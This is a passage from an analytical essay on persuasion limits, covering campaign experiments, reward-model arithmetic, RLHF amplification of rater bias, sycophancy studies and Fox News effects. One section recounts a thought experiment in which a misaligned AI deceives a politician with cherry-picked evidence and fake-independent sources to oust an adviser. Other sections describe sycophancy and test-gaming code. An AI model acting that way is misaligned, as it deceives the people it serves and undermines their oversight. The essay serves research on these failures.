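David Broockman and Joshua Kalla used that election to compare two explanations for weak campaign effects. If voters are such committed partisans that no information persuades them, messages about either man should fail. If they instead weigh new information against what they already know, messages about Biden should work better. The researchers assembled more than 400 messages. Some were vague attacks, taken largely from real campaigns, and others gave specific facts.

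Messages about Biden had much larger effects than messages about Trump. People rated Trump lower on the subject a message covered, so they did not simply reject what they read, but their overall opinion of him hardly moved. This is what we would expect if they already had strong opinions of him. The effects also came mainly from partisans who moved towards the other side, not from wavering supporters who returned to their own. Specific messages were much more persuasive than vague ones.

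This is the most direct evidence for the conditions argument from inside a general election, but it compares only two candidates. Voters both knew more about Trump than about Biden and felt more strongly about him, and the design cannot fully separate the effects of knowledge from those of feelings. The advantage of specific facts is also hard to reconcile with the archive of campaign advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues studied, in which new facts did not reliably predict success. Perhaps viewers already knew many of the facts in those advertisements. Broockman himself has also asked why a voter who really followed Bayes' rule would believe anything a campaign tells them.

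If weak priors matter so much, advertisements should work better early in an election year, but Coppock and colleagues found no such advantage for primary advertisements in 2016. A plausible explanation, though one offered after the result, is that most Americans already knew Hillary Clinton and Trump, so their priors may have been strong before the first primary.

### Ten minutes on the doorstep

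In Miami, Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied a subject that many people had thought less about. The county had passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and local campaigners feared a backlash. The researchers invited 68,378 registered voters to take an online survey that did not mention canvassing, and 1,825 completed it. They randomly assigned these respondents to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. The 501 who came to the door made up two comparable groups.

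The 56 canvassers asked voters for their views, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, and invited them to talk about a time when someone had judged them for being different. They then encouraged voters to connect that memory with what transgender people go through. The conversations lasted about ten minutes.

Afterwards, the voters who had talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them than the recycling group did on a survey scale called a feeling thermometer. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The voters remained more accepting in every follow-up survey, including the last one three months later, and the effect appeared among both Democrats and Republicans.

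Results for the law itself were weaker. The first two follow-up surveys found no difference in support. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", so they defined it in the question from the third survey on. The group that had talked about transgender people was then 0.36 points more supportive, on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers next showed everyone an attack advertisement from a campaign against such laws elsewhere. Support fell in both groups, but a gap of 0.40 points remained. By the last survey the advertisement's effect had gone, and the gap was 0.30. Broockman and Kalla tested the 0.40 and 0.30 gaps with a test that counts only differences in the expected direction. Both would fall just short of statistical significance on the usual two-sided test.

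The study weakens any claim that a short conversation can't shift a deep-seated attitude, since influential theories held that people form such prejudices in childhood and keep them. But Broockman and Kalla warn that attitudes towards transgender people may be less entrenched than attitudes towards racial minorities or gay people. A voter who doesn't know the word "transgender" has probably heard few arguments on the subject and so, in Bayesian terms, has a weak prior.

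The same researchers found that Working America's canvassers, who also spoke to voters on their doorsteps, had no detectable effect on the choice of candidate near the 2016 general election. Those voters received the message just as the Miami voters did, so getting people's attention cannot be enough. The results might differ because of how settled each question was, or because of the canvassers' methods. The Miami canvassers spent most of their time asking and listening, whereas the election canvassers mainly explained candidates' records. The two sets of experiments do not show which mattered more.

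### An adviser people have reason to believe

Voters know that a campaign is biased, which in the Bayesian example makes each of its messages weak evidence. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that people are wrong to imagine a persuasive AI as a salesman. The post is about AI systems that outperform people at every job done remotely and that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a system would be right about most things, and people who relied on it would do better than people who did not, so believing it would usually be in a person's interest.

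The post's main example is a busy politician whose AI is trying to get rid of a long-serving human adviser. The AI has given surprising and correct advice before, and ignoring it once cost the state $40 million. It now reports that the adviser is working against the politician. A think tank's report, letters from voters and remarks from staff all seem to support this claim. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI picks out the weakest counterarguments. Six sources seem to confirm the story, but all six trace back in some way to the same AI.

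The table shows both parts of the example. A source with a long record of being right has a small variance, so one message from it moves even a strong prior by 15 points. The politician also treats six connected sources as independent, and so gives them far too much weight. The vigilance Mercier describes offers little protection here, because a politician who carefully tracked who is competent would trust this AI more as its record improved.

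The post concedes that even such an AI could not convince people of far crazier things, such as that 1 + 1 = 3, and adds that it probably would not need to. This limit is real and comes from the audience, but it seems to cover only claims that people can quickly check for themselves, so it would not protect evaluators on claims that are harder to check.

One commenter objected that human technical advisers already know things that politicians don't and have their own interests, and that they have influence without being extremely persuasive. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar, manageable problems unless decision-makers could no longer follow events at all. The post's author replied that human advisers cannot reach many decision-makers at once, and that politicians have done most of the thinking about whom to believe. An AI that summarises a politician's documents and conversations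 would take over part of that thinking.

The commenter agreed that people would be tempted to defer to such a system, but called this a problem of deference to competence, not persuasion. The distinction matters for someone who wants to train AI to argue well or badly, but less for whether persuasion has a ceiling, because the effect is just as large if people change their minds out of trust in the speaker.

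The argument is a thought experiment, and the post says it deliberately assumes a pessimistic case where AI systems are trying to deceive, may collude, and face no countermeasures. A politician with a second, independent adviser would be much better protected. Still, the example shows that campaigns, which nearly everyone knows are one-sided, provide little evidence about how persuasive a source that has earned trust could be.

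### What would show a limit in the mind

If campaign conditions limit persuasion, then guaranteeing attention, removing rival messages and adding independent evidence should each move a person's views further toward the message's position. If the limit is in the person's mind, their views should stop short of that position whatever the persuader adds.

Diminishing effects from additional messages are not enough to show that persuasion has a ceiling. In the Bayesian example, the first ten messages move the long-time resident by 11.5 points and the last ten of a hundred move them by less than half a point, even though the model has no ceiling. To show a ceiling, researchers would have to find that people stop changing their views well before the formula predicts, in response to messages that do not share a common error. Testing this requires many messages from different sources, but the campaign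 experiments usually sent one or two.

The conditions argument also becomes unfalsifiable if its supporters explain every failure of persuasion by saying that the audience must have had a strong prior. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how much people know and how sure they are before the message arrives, and predicting the effect from that. The comparison of Biden and Trump did this roughly, by relying on a difference in information that anyone could see in advance.

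The simple Bayesian account has a harder time explaining why campaign effects fade. It implies that people should keep what they learn from an advertisement, yet one of the television effects that Kalla and Broockman reviewed was gone within a week. Later rival messages might have wiped it out, but people may also just forget. Forgetting is a mental limit on how long one message can have an effect. A persuader who talks to the same person every day could overcome it by repeating the message, and the Miami conversations show that some effects last for months without repetition.

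Zaller himself has named some opinions that might be limits of the stronger kind. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012), he stands by the core of his model but says his book understated opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape. His examples from American history include racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. He also cites research by Gabriel Lenz, which found that voters adopt their party leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. That would limit how much a changed attitude affects behaviour.

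However, Zaller notes that leaders often choose not to challenge opinions of this kind, even when they would like to. In 1963, President Kennedy believed that voters would remove him from office if South Vietnam fell to communism, and he acted on that belief even though polls showed no such deep commitment. If nobody dares to argue against an opinion, it will look immovable even if it could be changed. Testing whether it could be changed would require a leader whom those voters trust to argue against it for years.

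## The argument that small biases in ratings are enough

The ceiling argument and the conditions argument are both about how far a persuader can move one person, which people who make the selection argument say hardly matters for AI training. They can grant that evaluators are as stubborn as voters, and that a persuasive style wins only slightly more comparisons than it should. But a developer repeatedly adjusts the AI towards whatever the reward model scores higher. If the slight bias always favours the same features, every adjustment can push the AI a little further towards them. The AI could become much more persuasive without ever influencing any single evaluator much.

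An evaluator's choice helps to shape how the AI writes its later answers. Campaigns lack this feedback. A canvasser who wins one vote in 800 conversations gains only that vote, and it gives them no advantage in the next conversation.

It is hard to dispute that a small bias shared by raters gets into the reward model. But the bias then dominates the AI's outputs only under certain conditions, which we can work out with simple arithmetic.

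### From choices to a reward

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each output a number, its reward, and assumes that only the difference between two rewards matters:

**chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))**

This is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Inverting the function gives the reward difference as the natural logarithm of the odds, or the log-odds.

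Suppose confident answers win 53 percent of comparisons with hesitant answers of equal quality. The per-judgment effect, the shift in an evaluator's chance of preferring an output when true quality is equal, is then 3 percentage points. The natural logarithm of the odds, 53 ÷ 47, is about 0.12, so a reward model that fits these choices well will give a confident answer about 0.12 more reward than an equally good hesitant one.

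This bias would be hard to detect in one evaluator's work. In 100 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 5 points, so a 3-point excess could easily be luck. In 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a point, so a 3-point excess is six standard errors and very unlikely to be luck.

The selection argument works with small biases but not with arbitrarily small ones, because smaller biases are harder to learn. A bias of 0.13 points, the same size as the average effect of campaign contact near a general election, would take about 590,000 comparisons to reach even two standard errors.

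The argument also depends on the bias being consistent. Evaluators make random mistakes, but these favour confident answers as often as hesitant ones. If a third of all choices flipped at random, the 53 percent win rate would shrink to 51 percent, and a developer would need nine times as many comparisons to detect the bias equally well. Random mistakes therefore slow learning down without changing what a reward model eventually learns to favour. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a large AI model in place of human evaluators. When they added noise that reversed about a third of 300,000 choices, the results still improved with more data in roughly the same pattern.

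A bias that evaluators share does not cancel out in this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that such a bias could arise even among people with different tastes, because many evaluators work for long periods under similar stressful conditions, which might shift their preferences in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured the effect.

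A developer can't detect a bias that all evaluators share by collecting more comparisons. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that two explanations fit the choices equally well: either confident answers really are better, or every evaluator has the same unjustified preference for them. The choices do show how evaluators differ, so a developer could still spot one whose preference for confident answers is unusually strong.

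### Picking the best of 64 answers

Whether a weight of 0.12 matters depends on what else earns reward. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the AI writes n answers to a request and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

In a simple model, answers vary in quality and in persuasiveness, which are unrelated and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the two, with a weight of 1 on quality and 0.12 on persuasiveness. An answer one standard deviation better than an equally persuasive rival then wins 73 percent of the time, while an answer one standard deviation more persuasive than an equally good rival wins 53 percent of the time.

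The highest of 64 random draws from a bell curve lies about 2.34 standard deviations above the average. The winning answer's score is that far above average, and the two features share the gain according to their weights:

**gain in a feature = 2.34 × its weight ÷ √(sum of the squared weights)**

With weights of 1 and 0.12, the square root is about 1.007. The winning answer is about 2.3 standard deviations better than average but only 0.3 standard deviations more persuasive, so the bias still affects which answer wins, but much less than quality does.

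Now suppose the questions are so hard that evaluators can barely judge quality, so the weight on quality falls to 0.05. An answer one standard deviation better than its rival then wins only 51 percent of the time. The square root is now 0.13. Quality rises by 0.9 and persuasiveness by 2.2. The evaluators are no more biased than before, since the weight on persuasiveness is still 0.12.

The table adds other cases. Gains are in units of each feature's original standard deviation.

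| Case | Weight on quality | Weight on persuasiveness | Gain in quality | Gain in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators see quality well | 1 | 0.12 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Evaluators see both equally | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Evaluators barely see quality | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Answers differ a tenth as much in quality | 1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Answers differ ten times as much in persuasiveness | 1 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 18 |

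In the fourth row, the AI has improved so much that its answers are almost equally good. Evaluators would still notice a difference in quality if there were one, but the answers differ so little in quality that persuasiveness decides most comparisons. In the last row, persuasiveness can increase far more than quality can.

Persuasiveness therefore dominates only if quality is hard to see, if quality has little room left to improve, or if persuasiveness can vary much more. Selecting harder doesn't make it dominate, because the best of a million answers would be about 4.8 standard deviations better than average and 0.6 more persuasive, the same ratio as before.

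Many small biases could also add up. Evaluators might slightly favour features such as confidence, length, flattery and neat formatting for their own sake. If each had a weight of 0.12, it would take about 69 unrelated features to have as much influence together as quality with a weight of 1. If quality had a weight of only 0.3, six or seven would be enough.

Quality rises even in the third row. It would fall only if more persuasive answers tended to be lower in quality, for example because they leave out awkward facts. With weights of 0.05 on quality and 0.12 on persuasiveness, and a correlation of −0.5 between them, the highest-rated of 64 answers is 0.2 standard deviations worse than average and 2.1 more persuasive. If the weight on quality were 1, no correlation could make quality fall. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.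 Selection makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour tends to go with high reward in the starting model's own answers. Evaluators can therefore reward quality and still end up selecting worse answers.

### Training with a limit on drift

Developers more often train the AI further than pick from its answers. They usually penalise drift, meaning how far the AI's probabilities for different answers move from those of the starting model. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Training aims to maximise the average reward minus the drift times a penalty coefficient that the developer chooses.

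This problem has an exact solution. The best possible AI takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(reward ÷ penalty coefficient), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a feature that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this slides the whole curve along without changing its width:

**shift in a feature's average = its weight ÷ penalty coefficient**

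With a coefficient of 0.5 and weights of 1 on quality and 0.12 on persuasiveness, quality rises by 2 standard deviations and persuasiveness by 0.24. If evaluators can barely detect quality, so that its weight is only 0.05, and the coefficient is also 0.05, quality rises by 1 standard deviation and persuasiveness by 2.4. In both cases, the ratio between the two increases equals the ratio between the weights.

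Picking the best of 64 answers forces the features to compete, because the answer with the best facts is rarely also the most charming. Under a fixed penalty coefficient they don't compete, so persuasiveness rises by 0.12 divided by the coefficient no matter how well evaluators recognize quality.

The effect is easiest to see with a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as an opening compliment. Training multiplies the odds of that feature by e^(weight ÷ penalty coefficient). Suppose half of the starting model's answers open with a compliment, and evaluators prefer those answers 53 percent of the time. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3 and the share of answers with a compliment rises to 77 percent. With a coefficient of 0.05, the share rises to 92 percent. A 3-point bias can therefore produce a habit that appears in nearly every answer, even when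 the evaluators are excellent judges of quality. This is the strongest case for the selection argument, but the AI's answers don't get worse unless the habit itself does harm.

Features that start out rare stay fairly rare. If only 1 percent of answers open with a compliment, the same training raises the share to 3 or 10 percent. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification almost disappears when the starting model nearly always gives the same answer whatever the user thinks, because training then has hardly any other answers to favour.

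Ferrara and colleagues ran an experiment of this type. They signed each answer in a set of comparisons with a first name that suggests a gender and a race, then simulated 60 evaluators biased towards some of the names. They trained the AI on the evaluators' choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. The AI used favoured and unfavoured names equally at first, but after training it had a 96 percent probability of using a favoured one. This confirms that training amplifies a shared bias. But the planted bias averaged about 1.0 in log-odds, which means the answer with the favoured name would win 73 percent of comparisons between equally good answers. The experiment is therefore not evidence about a bias as small as 3 points.

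The mathematics also limits how far amplification can go. Aouad and colleagues prove that when rewards follow a bell curve, the average gain can't exceed the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by √(2 × drift), so doubling that limit requires four times the drift. They also find that the useful amount of drift grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. These limits slow gains in both persuasiveness and quality.

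All of this assumes bell curves, which have very few extreme values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers reward models whose errors are occasionally enormous. An AI can then earn arbitrarily high reward, with little drift from the starting model, by producing a few answers that the reward model badly overrates. Its true quality would be no better than the starting model's. The reward models they measured did not seem to have such errors, though they warn that future ones might.

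### When more training makes answers worse

In practice, too much training often lowers quality, an effect called over-optimization, though this never happens in the simple examples with unrelated features. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings cost too much for an experiment of that size, so they used a large reward model in place of human evaluators and called its scores the gold reward. This model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those judgments. They then optimized an AI against the smaller models and measured how the gold reward changed.

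The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed a simple curve, where *d* is the square root of the drift and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data:

**gold reward = d × (a − b × d)**

The gain peaks when *d* reaches *a* ÷ 2*b* and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which trains the AI by rewarding its answers, followed a similar formula with log *d* in place of the second *d*. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the fall. In their experiments, a drift penalty did not raise the peak and had mostly the same effect as stopping training earlier.

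They divide the problem into two main parts. The first appears in the best-of-64 example. If a score is quality plus an unrelated error, the gain in the score splits between the two in proportion to their variances. With weights of 1 on quality and 0.12 on error, the squared weights are 1 and 0.0144, so almost 99 percent of the gain is quality. With weights of 0.05 and 0.12, only 15 percent is. But an unrelated error can only dilute the gain, so it can't explain why the gold reward eventually fell.

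The second part, which they think mainly causes the fall, is that training leads the AI to write answers unlike any the reward model has learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may score an absurdly long answer higher still. Methods such as DPO do without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same rise and fall in AI systems trained with them. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

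Over-optimization is a different problem from the one in the selection argument, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that argument. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the smaller reward models failed to copy a stand-in evaluator whose judgments were correct by definition. They say the experiment does not capture the mismatch between what evaluators choose and what they want. Over-optimization would happen even with evaluators who could not be persuaded. It may support the selection argument indirectly, because a reward model that has learned "confident answers are slightly better" might apply that rule to levels of confidence that would put any human evaluator off. A developer could catch that by showing the new answers to evaluators again, but this check would miss a bias that the evaluators themselves have.

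### Agreement with the user

The best-studied shared bias is a preference for answers that agree with the user. Researchers call an AI's habit of telling users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They used a form of logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held constant.

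No feature made more than about a 6-point difference to an answer's chance of being chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3 percent of choices in held-out data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same comparisons. The evaluators' choices therefore seem to result from many small preferences, none of them decisive, as the selection argument describes. However, GPT-4 labelled the features, so the analysis holds truthfulness equal only to the extent that those labels are accurate.

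The evidence on whether training amplifies this preference is mixed. When Sharma and colleagues picked the best of up to 32 answers with the reward model Anthropic had used for its chatbot Claude 2, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. But some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present before that stage, so ratings can't be its only source.

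They also tried a harder test with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they asked an AI to agree convincingly with a user who held it, then used a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's reward model scored these sycophantic answers above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time. Human evaluators without internet access also mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Experiments that train an AI to win over human evaluators test the danger more directly.

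The researchers told an AI to be sycophantic, then used Claude 2's reward model to look for truthful answers among 4,096 of its responses. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent when the judge always preferred the truth. For those questions, the reward model's scores depended only weakly on truthfulness, much as in the case where the weight on quality is 0.05.

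Experiments by Shapira and colleagues help explain why results on amplification are mixed. The researchers took factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of answers made the AI agree with the user more often on those questions and correct the user more often on the rest. The same training can increase sycophancy on some questions while reducing it on most, which an overall average hides.

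In the latest check, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) argue that earlier work overcounted sycophancy, because agreeing with a user who is right is just good advice. In three large sets of human comparisons, they used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it.

| Data | Winner more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Gap |
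|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment, five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues say these gaps are weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. They conclude that the data weaken the simple account in which ratings teach AI to flatter people. They seem right about that account, but the data are less reassuring about training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of the time in the first two sets and 52.5 percent in the third. These figures don't hold quality equal, so they may overstate the bias. Still, a 59 percent win rate corresponds to a weight of about 0.36, three times the weight in the best-of-64 example. It is fair to call this preference weak, but the selection argument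 is about the effect of weak preferences.

The differences between the datasets are more encouraging. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's voters, +3.4 among Anthropic's crowdworkers and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This suggests that a preference for inappropriate agreement depends on who is judging and what the developer asks them to do, rather than being fixed in human nature.

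### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

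OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

This fits the arithmetic well. A developer can produce this result by giving more weight to a slightly biased signal and less to the signal that was correcting it, even if users are no easier to please than before. But OpenAI described its account as an early assessment. It changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

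OpenAI's checks before the release failed to stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The trial could not have revealed the bias, because it relied on the approval of the same kind of people whose approval had helped to cause it.

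That bias was also easy to see once the model was in wide use, because its hundreds of millions of users could recognise flattery. OpenAI began the full rollback three days after completing the release. A bias that is harder to recognise, such as one towards plausible errors in advanced chemistry, might not attract any complaints.

### Correcting the bias

One remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Ferrara and colleagues give each evaluator a number for how much they favour a particular feature, so that training can attribute some of their preference for answers with that feature to bias. This removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift that DPO had caused in the experiment with names. With 227 real evaluators and no planted bias, it removed about half of the increase in answer length.

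A developer has to identify a feature before it can correct a bias towards it. Someone also has to decide how common that feature should be, because the choices can't show whether a preference is a bias. When Ferrara and colleagues corrected for only one of the two features in the names, the AI stayed biased towards the other.

Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for sycophancy. It subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers that training can't make the AI agree with false beliefs more often than the starting model did. They prove that this changes the rest of the AI's behaviour as little as possible. To apply it, a developer must know which of the users' beliefs are false and be able to detect agreement reliably. An AI might also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. They didn't test the penalty in training, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar one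 reduced sycophancy.

### Better evaluators and automatic checks

Expert evaluators instead increase the weight on quality. In the worst of the best-of-64 cases, raising that weight from 0.05 to 0.10 changes the gains to 1.5 for quality and 1.8 for persuasiveness. Raising it to 0.5 changes them to 2.3 and 0.5. So experts can help even if a confident tone sways them, as long as they are much better than other evaluators at seeing whether the answer is right.

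A developer may not need expensive experts for every comparison. *DeDPO* (2026), a study of AI that makes images, used an AI judge for most comparisons and found that the judge's mistakes were systematic, not random. It treats a small set of high-quality labels as the natural way to correct them. That works only where some people can reliably tell which output is better. On questions that are hard even for experts, ratings again depend less on quality, and an AI that surpassed experts would create more such questions.

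Automatic checks can remove the bias entirely. When code is graded only by whether it passes a test, a confident explanation of why it works doesn't affect the grade. The weight on persuasiveness is then zero, so training can't amplify it. Shapira and colleagues note that such a check rewards wrong answers only if someone has specified it badly. An AI can exploit that mistake, for instance by writing code that handles only the cases in the test. And no such test exists for most of what people ask a chatbot, including whether to leave a job or how to interpret a political dispute.

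Many developers fill that gap with AI judges, which are cheaper than people and don't get tired, but these can bring the bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that would lead an AI judge to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They chose 20 and trained a small model against grading instructions that either stressed those values or played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on instructions that stressed the values agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often. When the values were picked at random instead, the rate rose in some cases and fell in others.

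None of these remedies would help if a developer wanted a persuasive model. The developer could train a reward model on how far people's beliefs moved, as researchers have done for experiments on AI persuasion. That would reward persuasion directly, without relying on a small bias in ratings.

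## Does sustained one-sided media change votes and behaviour?

The campaign experiments usually sent people one or two messages, but a television viewer may hear one side every evening for ten years. If settled views also limit the total effect of long exposure, those ten years should change few votes. But if they only weaken each message, regular viewers should slowly come to differ politically from similar people who don't watch.

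Most of the evidence on whether one-sided media changes votes and behaviour comes from natural experiments, in which people's exposure depended on a cable contract, a hill blocking the signal or a local boycott. Comparing viewers with everyone else isn't enough, because people choose channels they already agree with.

### Fox News in some towns and not others

Rupert Murdoch launched the Fox News Channel in October 1996. Each local cable company decided whether to carry it, and adding it often meant dropping another channel. Companies that signed early offered it in far more towns. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought one of the first companies to sign, carried Fox News in 32.5 percent of the 1,955 towns it served. Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5 percent of its 1,592 towns.

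DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, used these differences to compare 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News than in similar towns without it. Republican vote shares in the two groups had not been diverging in elections before the channel existed. They estimate that Fox News gained the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide in 2000, when George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

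Half a point looks as small as the campaign effects, but most people in these towns never watched the channel. When a cable company carried Fox News, the share of residents who watched it for at least half an hour a week rose by only 2.5 to 3.7 points. Some people without it on cable watched anyway, perhaps by satellite. Dividing the extra votes by the extra viewers, with small corrections for turnout and for existing Republicans, gives the persuasion rate. It depends heavily on who counts as a viewer and which towns the researchers compare:

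| Who counts as a viewer | Towns in the same congressional district | Towns in the same county |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who recalled watching in the past week | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| Anyone whose diary showed at least half an hour in a week | 11.6% | 28.3% |

The figures in the second row are probably too high. Someone who watched for twenty minutes a week could also have changed their vote, but under the diary measure that vote counts as a heavier viewer's. The estimates are also imprecise. For example, the 28.3 percent figure has a standard error of about 10 points.

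Some of the gain came from turnout, which is easier to change through persuasion than party choice. Fox News increased turnout, particularly in Democratic districts, and the rates in the table count both non-voters who turned out for the Republicans and Democrats who switched. In *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated a separate rate for Democrats who switched, and their main estimate was still 4 to 8 percent.

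Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox News did not cover directly, so its viewers seem to have moved towards the party in general, not just the candidates it promoted. The Fox News effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which fits the conditions argument if the other channels supplied rival messages.

Fox News's effect did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, even though DellaVigna and Kaplan argue that its slant should have been clear by 2000. They suggest that viewers may not discount biased news enough. But an earlier draft of their paper found no effect, so independent confirmation matters more than usual.

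### Channel numbers and later elections

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, provided some of that confirmation but also found a flaw in the earlier data. Nearly 40 percent of the places that DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as having no Fox News on cable actually had it. With corrected data, the estimated effect falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

By the mid-2000s almost every cable system carried Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu used Fox News's channel number instead. Channels with low numbers get more viewers, and cable companies often gave a new channel the next free number. The number Fox News got depended on when a company upgraded its equipment and which other channels it was negotiating with. That number did not predict how an area had voted in 1996, before Fox News could have had an effect. It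 also did not predict how much local satellite subscribers, who had a different channel list, watched Fox News.

Where Fox News had a channel number one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 more minutes a week on average, and this extra viewing raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among those who watched more because of the lower number. Microeconomic Insights' *Bias in cable news* restates the result for 2008, when John McCain's vote share was 0.27 points higher for every ten positions earlier that Fox News appeared in the channel lineup. The same method showed no clear effect for MSNBC, which became more liberal from about 2006.

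Martin and Yurukoglu then modelled what people watch and how it changes their views, and used the model to estimate what would have happened without Fox News on cable. They define the persuasion rate as the share of a channel's viewers who started on the other side and switched during the election cycle.

| Election | Republican vote share lost without Fox News | Persuasion rate, Fox News | Persuasion rate, MSNBC |
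|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 points | 58% | 16% |
| 2004 | 3.59 points | 27% | 0% |
| 2008 | 6.34 points | 28% | 8% |

In the model, the effect of Fox News grew because its audience roughly doubled and its coverage moved to the right. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu called the later effects "larger than we expected".

The model's estimates call for caution. McCain won a little under 46 percent of the vote in 2008, so the model implies that he would have won about 40 percent without Fox News, close to Barry Goldwater's share in his crushing 1964 defeat. A rough calculation shows why the estimated effect is so large. People watched Fox News for about 60 minutes a week on average, 24 times the 2.5 minutes that the channel-number comparison measures. Multiplying 0.3 points by 24 gives 7.2 points, not far from the model's result. That calculation assumes that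 the sixtieth minute persuades as well as the first few, and the channel-number data can't show whether it does. The model also lets people switch to other cable news channels but not to talk radio or websites.

Later work supports the smaller and more direct estimate. In *From Viewers to Voters* (2024), Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta, Matteo Pinna and Christopher Warshaw applied the channel-number method to more recent elections. They found that lowering the channel number by one standard deviation raised the Republican vote share by at least half a percentage point in races for president, Congress and governor. The effect grew from 2004 to 2016 and then levelled off.

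### Television in Russia and Ukraine

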